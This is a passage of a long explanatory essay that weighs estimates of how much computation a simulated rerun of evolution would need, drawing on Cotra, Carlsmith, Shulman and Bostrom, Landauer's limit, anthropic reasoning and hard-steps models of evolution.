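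Much of the disagreement comes from where experts place the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary, while others start from the cell's full biological complexity and ask for evidence that a simulation can leave any of it out. Neither group can show that the other is wrong, because neuroscientists cannot yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once.

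Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain is 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, assuming 10^11 neurons. The simple model falls inside this range and the Hodgkin-Huxley model just above it. The multicompartmental model would put a human brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the level he thinks has less than a 10% chance of being necessary, which is a reason to give little weight to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The group models that need the least computation, at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for a human brain, are below the range he finds plausible. Applied to 10^25 neurons for a billion years, his range gives a total of 3 × 10^43 to 3 × 10^47 FLOP.

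However, this calculation probably overestimates the computation done by small animals' brains. A human neuron has thousands of synapses, whereas a *C. elegans* neuron has about 25. If most of the computation happens in synapses, it is better to estimate it per synapse. By Cotra's estimates, a human brain performs 1 to 10 FLOP per synapse per second and a worm's performs 1.3, so she treats the two consistently. Carlsmith's range extends a factor of 100 on either side of 10^15. Applying the same margin to Cotra's total gives 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP, if a synapse performs about as much computation in a worm as in a person.

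As of 2020, nobody had confirmed that 10^4 FLOP/s, the figure Cotra uses for *C. elegans*, is enough to simulate the worm's nervous system. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, but Carlsmith reports that nobody had by then built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told him that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. This doesn't show that 10^4 FLOP/s is too little, because the modellers may lack measurements or ideas rather than computing power.

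More measurements might not settle the question either. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and manipulate its every operation, but still couldn't work out in any meaningful way how the chip processes information.

### Which organisms should count?

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, write that Cotra assumes the total brain activity of all animals with neurons measures what it took to produce human intelligence. Most of those animals are not our ancestors. The nematode lineage, for example, split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and selection among nematodes since then has not changed human genes.

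Cotra describes her worm as a stand-in for the "average ancestor", which she thinks was tiny. This is reasonable for brain size, since our ancestors were small for much of the period, but less reasonable for population size. The figure of 10^21 covers an entire phylum, while our ancestors at any one time belonged to a single interbreeding population. If a million species shared the 10^21 nematodes equally, each would have 10^15 members, and a lineage of that size would perform 10^35 FLOP in 10^16 seconds.

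We can get the same result from fewer animals with larger brains. If our lineage averaged 10^9 animals at 10^10 FLOP/s each (a million neurons at 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron), the total over 10^16 seconds is again 10^9 × 10^10 × 10^16 = 10^35 FLOP. Both calculations use invented averages, and either could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Our own species may have contributed a large share, since 10^7 people over 300,000 years would also perform about 10^35 FLOP. The few animals with large brains therefore matter a great deal in a count of the human lineage, but they make up a tiny share of the total for all animals.

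Even a count limited to our lineage should include the animals that died without offspring, not just those with descendants alive today, because selection works through the difference between animals that breed and animals that don't. Similarly, the computer had to evaluate all 512 Atari networks to find 16 parents.

The estimate may also need to include the other lineages, because a person who started a search with the first nervous systems would not know which branch led to intelligence. Suppose that each lineage takes 10^35 FLOP to run and has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a human-level mind. On average, a success would then take a million runs, or 10^41 FLOP. This matches Cotra's total only because the example has a million lineages, and real lineages share much of their history. Still, the example shows how both figures can be useful, since the smaller one measures the computation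 along the path that succeeded and the larger one is closer to what a search would require without knowing the path.

Other animals ate our ancestors, were eaten by them and competed with them, so a lineage that evolved alone would have faced different selection pressures. A rerun of evolution might manage with simple substitutes for most of these animals, or with far fewer of each. Cotra notes that natural populations are as large as their habitats can support, and thinks they were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation that evolution used, which is all that a count of past brain activity measures, from what people would need to run an evolution-like search with modern methods.

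Even the count of all animals leaves out organisms without brains. Eric Baum, a computer scientist whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, to show that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. The nematodes in the worked example account for 10^31 lives. Microbes could account for nearly all the rest. If 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes were replaced once a year for three billion years, about 10^40 would have lived.

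Converting these counts of creatures into FLOP requires an estimate of the computation per creature. If evaluating a microbe took only 10 FLOP, evaluating 10^40 microbes would take 10^41 FLOP, as much as all the brains in Cotra's estimate. Simulating a microbe's DNA and chemistry would take far more than 10 FLOP. Cotra concedes that even for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA properly might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She left such computation out because it would take time to estimate. To roughly compensate, she did not reduce her total for the ways in which engineers could improve on natural selection.

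Whether the estimate should include microbes depends on what evolution had achieved before the first neuron. Engineers can skip the chemistry of the cell, as Shulman and Bostrom say, but Baum argues that some developments relevant to AI came earlier than neurons, because the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable way to represent candidates for an evolutionary search. Representation also matters in computer searches, where a small change to a compact genome can scramble the network it describes. If engineers can design a genome in which most small changes have small effects, and from which large brains can still grow, they can start where the nervous system started. Otherwise they would also have to evolve the genome's organisation, and neither estimate includes the computation needed for that.

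## How much would bodies and an environment add?

Sempere's objection that neurons need surroundings applies to both counts of brain activity. He compares a rerun of evolution with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A computer running AlphaGo has to track the board as well as compute the network, because each position is the network's next input. In the same way, a rerun of evolution would have to compute the animals' surroundings as well as their brains.

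Jennifer Lin makes a similar objection to Cotra's forecast in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022). In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, a rerun of evolution needs an environment as complex as the Earth's, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and enough of a body to connect each brain to the environment. Without a body, a better brain couldn't find more food or escape more predators, so selection wouldn't favour it. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin doesn't expect the simulation to be a technical obstacle. She thinks it could take a significant share of the total computation, but doesn't say how much.

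With these additions, the cost of scoring one candidate becomes

FLOP per evaluation = length of life × (brain + body + share of the world)

where the terms in brackets are in FLOP/s. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the brain. The size of the other two terms depends on how detailed the world is and how many animals can share it.

### One world for all the animals

Sempere's low-compute example is Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a landscape of blocks. The recommended hardware can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. His high-compute example is a whole Earth, simulated as precisely as forecasters simulate the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt base their figure for this on an atmospheric model that ran on a machine with a peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They multiply both speeds by 10^16 seconds, Cotra's figure for the time since the first neurons, and get 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29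 FLOP. The larger figure is four trillionths of 10^41.

The estimate is also too high for the model it describes, because the machine simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes. That took 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, the same as Minecraft. Newer weather models use much more. Sempere mentions a £1.2 billion weather computer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it for 10^16 seconds would take 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is still negligible.

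However, all these figures are for simulating a single world, no matter how many animals live in it. The Minecraft hardware draws the landscape for one player. An atmospheric model calculates wind and temperature over large areas, but contains nothing for an animal to eat, climb or hide behind. Neither calculation includes a body or sensory input for each of 10^21 worms.

### A share for every animal

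The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Sempere by estimating how detailed a simulated world could be without adding much to Cotra's total. In her estimate, all the animal brains together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so a world that took 4 × 10^24 would raise the total by 40%, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in her estimate. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square of ten metres by ten could have 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is roughly the speed of a powerful graphics card, and Kokotajlo thinks it is probably enough for detailed physics. The simulation could also cover a smaller planet, or use less computation for empty regions.

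Dividing the same budget among animals changes the result. Ten billion animals of human size would get 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, which Kokotajlo thinks could provide almost photorealistic surroundings. But 10^21 worms would get only 4,000 FLOP/s each, less than half what Cotra allows for a worm's brain. A modest graphics processor of 10^11 FLOP/s for every worm would bring the total to 10^48 FLOP, ten million times Cotra's figure.

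Kokotajlo doubts that the worms matter much, and thinks one graphics card per human-sized creature is closer to the truth. He may be right, but the 10^41 FLOP he wants to use for larger animals comes from estimating the computation for the worms' brains. If a rerun doesn't need realistic worms, it may not need that much computation for their brains either. His reply works if 10^41 FLOP is a generous ceiling on the whole search, but is weaker if it is an estimate for the brains alone.

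A worm needs a body but not graphics, since it relies mainly on touch, temperature and chemicals. Suppose the computer divides the body into 25 segments and updates each one 100 times a second, at 100 FLOP per update. These invented figures describe a crude model, but it would still take 250,000 FLOP/s, or 25 times as much as the worm's brain. Bodies like this for all the worms would bring the total to about 3 × 10^42 FLOP. For a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, a body model a million times more detailed would add only 0.025%. Bodies therefore add the most, in proportion, to the animals with the smallest brains, which are the animals Cotra's total depends on.

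Cotra expects brains to take most of the computation. As she understands it, AI systems that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves, and larger networks could still play the same games better. If the brains grow while the world stays the same, the world's share of the total falls. If a candidate needs intelligent companions or rivals, these can be copies of the same network.

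A FLOP count leaves out some of the difficulties. Animals and objects move between Kokotajlo's squares, so the processors that handle neighbouring squares must constantly exchange information. A computer that stops simulating an empty valley must store enough detail to restore it unchanged when an animal returns. The simulation must also keep animals that affect one another in sync, which makes it harder to spread the work over many machines.

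### Every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* questions whether neurons deserve a special place in the count at all. During one animal's life, its brain does the learning, so it makes sense to count only the brain when we ask how much computation learning takes. In evolution, the thing that improves is the DNA. A neuron's activity affects the DNA of later generations only through survival and reproduction, and the same is true of the heart, the gut and the weather. The essay therefore counts every atom, at one FLOP per second each:

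10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The essay gives the result as 10^70, but its factors multiply to 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt consider the factor of a million arbitrary. They also consider one FLOP per atom per second far too low, because each atom's motion depends on the atoms around it. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so even one FLOP per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP.

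So 10^60 is neither an upper bound for simulating every atom nor a good estimate of what a search needs. Selection does act on whole animals, as the essay says, but a search only needs scores that rank the candidates roughly correctly. The position of each atom in an animal's liver would rarely change which of two brains scored higher. According to the essay, there is also little reason to think that AI researchers will run into its bound, since they have working human brains to learn from.

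| World | FLOP per simulated second | Total over 10^16 seconds | Compared with 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 parts in 100 trillion |
| One atmosphere, on the newer weather computer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 | 6 parts in a billion |
| A graphics card for every 10-metre square | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^40 | 40% |
| A simple body for every worm | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^42 | 25 times |
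| A graphics processor for every worm | 10^32 | 10^48 | 10 million times |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 times |

### A limit from the Earth's energy

Computing takes energy, and the Earth has a limited supply. This suggests another way to set an upper limit on how much computation evolution can have done, without counting animals or neurons. Landauer's principle provides the necessary conversion between energy and computation.

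Suppose a memory cell contains either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Before the reset the cell could be in two states, and afterwards only in one, so its entropy has fallen. (Entropy measures how many arrangements a system could be in.) The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell has lost, and they gain it as heat. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is

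E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. Operations that erase nothing escape the limit, but ordinary computers erase bits all the time. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) puts the minimum for a 32-bit FLOP at roughly 10^-19 joules, about a hundred-millionth of what current processors use.

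Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, applied the principle to the whole planet in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Ahuja and Schmidt describe his steps.

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget would cover about 10^47 erasures a year.
2. The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which makes each erasure 100 times as expensive.
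3. One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
4. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
5. Only one part in 100 to 1,000 of the energy went into evolution.

Erdil's last four steps remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year, or 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP over a billion years. He settles on 10^36 a year, or 10^45 in total.

The first two steps use well-known physics, but the others are rough guesses. The last is the hardest to defend, because it isn't clear what it means for energy to go into evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt would count all the activity of neurons as information processing, but they don't know whether to count decay, extinction or the loss of a gene from a population.

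Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Erdil's figure by using the efficiency of the human brain or body in place of Landauer's limit. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The whole body uses about 100 watts, so its efficiency is a fifth of that. They assume that the average joule of sunlight produced less computation than a joule used by a person, which is reasonable, since about half of the sunlight never reaches the ground. They report upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP with the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 with the body's, both a little below Cotra's total.

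But Ahuja and Schmidt's method, as they describe it, gives a much higher number. A billion years at 4 × 10^24 joules a year, converted at the brain's efficiency, comes to 2 × 10^47 FLOP. To get 6 × 10^40, they must have reduced this by a further factor of about three million, which they don't explain. Without that reduction, their limit is weaker than Erdil's. They published the work as an unpolished draft and warn that the conversion from energy to FLOP might be fundamentally flawed. Their revision is therefore not a good reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

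Even a reliable limit of this kind would apply only to the computing that living things did, not to the computation needed to simulate the Earth. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. When a stone falls into a pond, the ripples need only the energy of the fall, but a computer tracking every molecule of water would have to calculate each collision. Even a perfectly efficient computer, running at Landauer's limit, would need 10^41 joules to perform the 10^60 FLOP required to simulate every atom on Earth. That is 25 million times the Earth's energy budget for a billion years, which is 4 × 10^33 joules.

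### How much detail does intelligence need?

Ahuja and Schmidt first hoped to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but they made little progress in about 15 hours. One idea was to simulate only what human senses can detect, but this would leave out microbes, which influenced our ancestors' evolution despite being invisible to them. A smaller planet would take less computation, but it would have fewer habitats and animals, and so fewer mutations, though a programmer might compensate by changing the habitats more often. Skipping the periods when nothing important happened would also save computation, but no one knows which periods those were.

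An artificial environment could avoid most of these questions, and Shulman and Bostrom prefer one to a copy of nature. Testing an animal's abilities adequately might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain over a whole natural life. AI programs already develop in very abstract environments, such as symbolic worlds for proving theorems and tournaments of simple games. Natural environments also select poorly for intelligence in some respects. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. A designed environment could remove these disadvantages.

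Shulman and Bostrom imagine a sceptic who answers that general intelligence needs something close to the world in which our ancestors evolved. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, whereas a programmer has to use computation to simulate every detail. A designed world might also contain only the kinds of problem its designer thought of, and candidates could get high scores by exploiting its simplifications. The advantages of a designed environment are a good answer to someone who demands that every atom be simulated. But a sceptic can ask for much less detail than that and still want a world that takes far more computation than a board game.

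Realistic physics may matter less than it seems, because many of the problems an animal faces come from other animals, such as predators, rivals and mates, and the count of brain activity already includes their brains. A world with crude physics could therefore still pose hard problems. Recorded text and video would take even less computation, but they don't change in response to what a candidate does, so it couldn't learn by experiment as an animal does.

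MIT's *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence* evolved eyes and brains in simple video game worlds, and its results give some evidence for both sides. Agents that had to move quickly through a maze evolved vision spread over a wide area, while agents that had to tell food from poison evolved sharp, forward-facing eyes like cameras. The difference in task was enough to produce these different designs without realistic surroundings. However, larger brains kept improving performance only when the eyes became sharper too. If a simulated body or world supplies too little information, extra computation for the brain may be wasted. These agents are very far from general intelligence, so the experiments don't show how rich a world it would need.

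A neural network can now generate an environment by predicting what a viewer would see after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, did this in real time and kept its scenes consistent for a few minutes. Such a network doesn't have to calculate physics that nobody observes. But each animal would need its own stream of images, so the computation would grow with the number of animals, and the streams would have to agree whenever two animals met. Selection might also favour animals that exploited the network's errors.

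Shulman and Bostrom mention robotic bodies as another way around the problem. The search would then not have to simulate physics, just as evolution did not. But robots operate in real time, so the search could no longer run through a lifetime in seconds, and someone would have to build a body for every candidate.

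## Was Earth lucky, and would a rerun need many planets?

The estimates so far assume that one Earth's worth of evolution is enough to produce human-level intelligence. It was enough here, but Earth may have been lucky. If only one in a thousand planets with the same animals and the same amount of time produced a human-level species, the average computation needed for one success would rise from 10^41 FLOP to 10^44.

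Human evolution alone doesn't show how often evolution produces human-level intelligence, because only planets where this happens have anyone to ask the question. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because a planet where it didn't evolve would have nobody to notice its absence.

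### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the setup but can see only their own room. You are one of these people, and your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

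Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in your reference class, the group you compare yourself to. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is 100 times as likely after heads as after tails, because everyone has a low number after heads but only 1% of people do after tails. Seeing a low number therefore raises the chance of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

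The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you see your number you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number favours heads by the same ratio, so you should then think heads and tails equally likely.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance of heads after you see a number from 1 to 10 |
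|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The difficulty of evolving intelligence can take the place of the coin. If the reference class is evolved civilisations, SSA gives no reason to think that intelligence is easy to evolve rather than hard, since every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded in either case. But SSA does let us learn from traits that a civilisation could do without. If we start out thinking it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets like ours have sonar, seeing sonar on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

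SIA strongly favours easy intelligence. A world where most planets with life produce a civilisation has about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as a world where only one in 10^1000 does, so SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the first world by that amount. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured the second world by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting against it.

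However, SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would arise on a planet 4.5 billion years old in a galaxy with no visible neighbours. Advanced civilisations might also simulate vast numbers of observers with experiences like ours. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of the resources in space, having more of them would hardly increase the number of these observers. Shulman and Bostrom therefore accept that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

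If intelligence evolves only once per galaxy, a search could still need 10^11 runs to produce one mind, because a galaxy has at least 10^11 stars. SIA rules out the most extreme odds against intelligence evolving, but it doesn't show that one Earth's worth of computation is enough.

Many people also find SIA hard to accept. If we give any chance above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes us certain that we live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA could favor a bizarre theory, however implausible, if the theory implied enough observers, for example through endless copies of every planet on "other planes". Anyone who rejects SIA for these reasons needs evidence from the history of life that is undistorted by the selection effect.

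### Clever animals outside our own lineage

The selection effect guarantees that our ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that any other lineage did. Suppose that, on a planet like Earth, a simple nervous system had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving into one with the abilities of a crow. We would still find that our own ancestors had made this progress, but the chance of finding it in a separate lineage too would be about one in a million. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits, is therefore useful evidence about how hard those traits are to evolve.

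Shulman and Bostrom give several examples. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools and communicate visually. The ancestors of corvids, the family of crows and ravens, separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and can pass a mirror test of self-recognition.

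Crows count as a separate success only if their brains became complex independently of ours. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found circuits in bird brains that resembled those of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, and argued that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. If he was right, a single lucky event could explain both crows and apes. Luis Puelles later concluded that the circuits evolved separately, because they grow from different parts of the embryo's brain.

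Research published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked developing neurons in chickens, mice and geckos by measuring which genes were active in single cells. The mature circuits looked very similar but had formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) therefore attributes the similarity to convergent evolution.

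Bird and mammal brains did not evolve entirely separately. A second team, at Heidelberg University, made an atlas of the cell types in bird brains. According to University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, that all vertebrates share, but their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, evolved in their own way. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that influences how these brain regions develop. Experts still disagree about whether the results favour Karten or Puelles, Quanta Magazine reports.

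These findings make it less likely that our ancestors needed extraordinary luck after they separated from those of birds. They can't rule out earlier luck, because birds and mammals would both have inherited its results. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which evolved in many lineages but always use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor already had. Similarly, an obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor of octopuses and humans may have been essential to the intelligence of both. They also say that nervous systems evolved only once.

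Clever behaviour also doesn't show that an animal's brain could develop into something like ours. Chess programs beat people at chess, but programmers can't easily adapt the same algorithms to other tasks. If a crow's brain has similar limits, its evolution is weak evidence of how hard it is to reach human-level intelligence.

No other species is known to have reached human-level intelligence, but this may be because the first species to get there prevents others from following. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals. If the first species usually prevents others from following, most civilisations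 will be alone on their planets even where human-level intelligence evolves easily, so our being alone is only weak evidence that the last stretch is hard.

Shulman draws three possible conclusions from animal intelligence, each with different consequences for a search. If the whole path from worm to human is fairly easy, one run may be enough. If a hard step separates crows and chimpanzees from people, most runs would get no further than clever animals. If the worm's nervous system was unusually easy to extend, a search that began with a different kind of simple brain could get stuck much earlier, so engineers would have a reason to copy real neurons closely.

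### Why the dates matter

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from how long human evolution took. By current estimates the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Our species appeared about four fifths of the way through the available time. Carter found this suspicious because the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution depends on biology, so there was no obvious reason for the two timescales to be similar.

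Carter compared three possibilities. If civilisations typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If they typically took about as long to evolve as stars take to age, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. If they typically take far longer than a planet remains habitable, very few planets ever produce one, and those that do usually produce it late. He preferred the third, which implies that Earth was very lucky.

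He attributed the delay to a small number of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson examined how observation selection affects the timing of such steps, and showed why we can't recognise the hardest ones by how long they took. Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration with locks.

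Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by random guessing, and we hear about the attempt only if all five open. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but the other three times are similar, even though the hardest of those locks is a hundred times as hard as the easiest. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would show a similar time if it opened within the hour. A random guess is as likely to work early in the hour as late, so when a hard lock does open in time, we can learn almost nothing about its difficulty from how long it took.

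The dates are better evidence of how many hard steps there were. If there were n, they divide the habitable period into n + 1 stretches that are equally long on average, and the last stretch is the time left after the final step. The chance of completing all n steps by time t grows as t^n. So among planets that succeed before their habitable period T ends, the share that succeed by time t is (t/T)^n. The table applies this formula to a planet that took 4.5 billion years of a habitable period lasting 5.6 billion.

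| Number of hard steps | Average time left over | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 42% |
| 7 | 700 million years | 22% |
| 12 | 400 million years | 7% |
| 100 | 55 million years | 3 in 10 billion |

Four hard steps best fit the 1.1 billion years of habitability that Earth has left. Carter first proposed one or two, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for several billion more years. Shulman and Bostrom set the limit at seven, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite later work in which up to twelve are plausible. The exact limit is uncertain, but the model rules out hundreds of hard steps, so luck can't have sped up every part of our history, and ordinary selection must have been enough between a few improbable events.

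Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A rough calculation supports this. If human intelligence was the last of seven hard steps, the other six would fall at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6 million ÷ 4,500 million, or 0.8%.

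But a single step can still be extremely improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how the origin of language might have been such a step. On one theory, human language depends on an ability to combine two items into a set and then combine that set with other items. If this ability required N particular genetic variants, none of them useful without the rest, its chance would fall as 2^-N. With 66 variants, that is about one in 10^20. Other researchers think language developed gradually under selection, as the eye did, with each stage bringing some advantage. If so, the improbability would largely disappear.

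The limit on recent steps also assumes that evolution never loses a step once it has occurred. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) drops this assumption. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, successful planets tend to complete their hard steps faster and faster towards the end, because an advance made much earlier would probably have been lost. The last 500 million years, which a search beginning with nervous systems would have to repeat, could then contain hard steps that earlier researchers overlooked.

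### Were there any hard steps?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how much the dates support Carter's argument. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. To assume little about the expected wait for each one, they initially gave equal weight to every factor of ten from about five minutes, a little faster than bacteria can divide, to 10^19 years. They then updated those weights using dates from the fossil record, allowing for the fact that we could only observe a history in which all four had happened.

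About 89% of the resulting probability went to combinations in which a planet like Earth has less than a one in 10^24 chance of producing intelligence. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so in those cases we would probably be alone in it.

Much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumptions. Before Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used any dates, their assumptions already implied a 29% probability that the chance of success was below one in 10^24. The dates are strong evidence against very short waits, but they fit a wait of 100 billion years about as well as one of 10^19 years, so the relative probability of these two waits depends on the range assumed at the start. If the longest allowed wait were 10 billion years, there would be a 50% probability that the chance of success was better than 1%. They consider such a low limit unreasonable because nobody knows enough about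 these transitions to justify it.

A search would also avoid most of the bad luck in their calculation. Engineers don't need to wait for life or complex cells, and they can program recombination instead of waiting for sex to evolve. Shulman makes the same point about many-celled bodies, which engineers don't need to evolve to build a computer. Of the four transitions, only human intelligence clearly belongs in a rerun that starts with the first nervous systems.

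The astronomer Charles Lineweaver reviewed the work in *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference. According to a reply in Inference, he broadly accepts that human evolution on Earth had a low chance, but objects to applying that chance to other planets without good reason to think that the same transitions happen there. His objection matters less for a rerun than for the search for aliens, because a rerun would deliberately follow Earth's path.

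Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. Carter rejected fast evolution because he saw no reason why our arrival should have been delayed, but geologists have suggested several. People can't live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Earlier transitions may also have had to wait for oxygen, nutrients or cooler seas.

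Mills and colleagues offer several reasons, other than the improbability that biologists often infer, why a transition might seem to have happened only once. The first lineage to make the transition may leave no opportunity for others, or destroy the conditions that made it possible. Other lineages may also have succeeded and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired similar structures 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, whereas the older event led to more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about it.

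If Mills and colleagues are right, a rerun would need little or no correction for luck, because a programmer can give simulated animals all the oxygen they need from the start. But they don't claim to have refuted Carter, and their account explains the delay before oxygen rose better than it explains the 400 million years that followed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of their model in which the last two steps were impossible until oxygen levels were high enough. The fast rates became more likely, but more than 60% of the probability still went to success rates below one in 10^12.

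Astronomers may eventually be able to test the disagreement. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common among older Earth-like planets if hard steps don't exist. Finding that they are common would show that photosynthesis is not a rare accident, but we would need signs of alien technology to learn whether the same is true of the brains that evolved later.

### One long run or many short ones?

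Suppose Earth had only a 10^-20 chance of producing intelligence in the time available. If every star had one suitable planet, the observable universe would then contain about 10,000 civilisations. A search that started afresh after each failure would need 10^20 runs on average, which would increase the computation required from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP.

But a simulated Sun doesn't have to burn out. The programmer could let a single run continue, and with n hard steps its chance of success grows as T^n, where T is now the length of the run. Multiplying the time by k multiplies the chance by k^n. To raise the chance from 10^-20 to about 1, we need k^n = 10^20, so

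k = 10^(20/n)

| Hard steps | How much longer the run must be | Total, starting from 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 |
| 4 | 100,000 times | 10^46 |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 |

With ten steps, the same correction would raise the estimate of 10^45 FLOP from the Earth's energy supply to 10^47.

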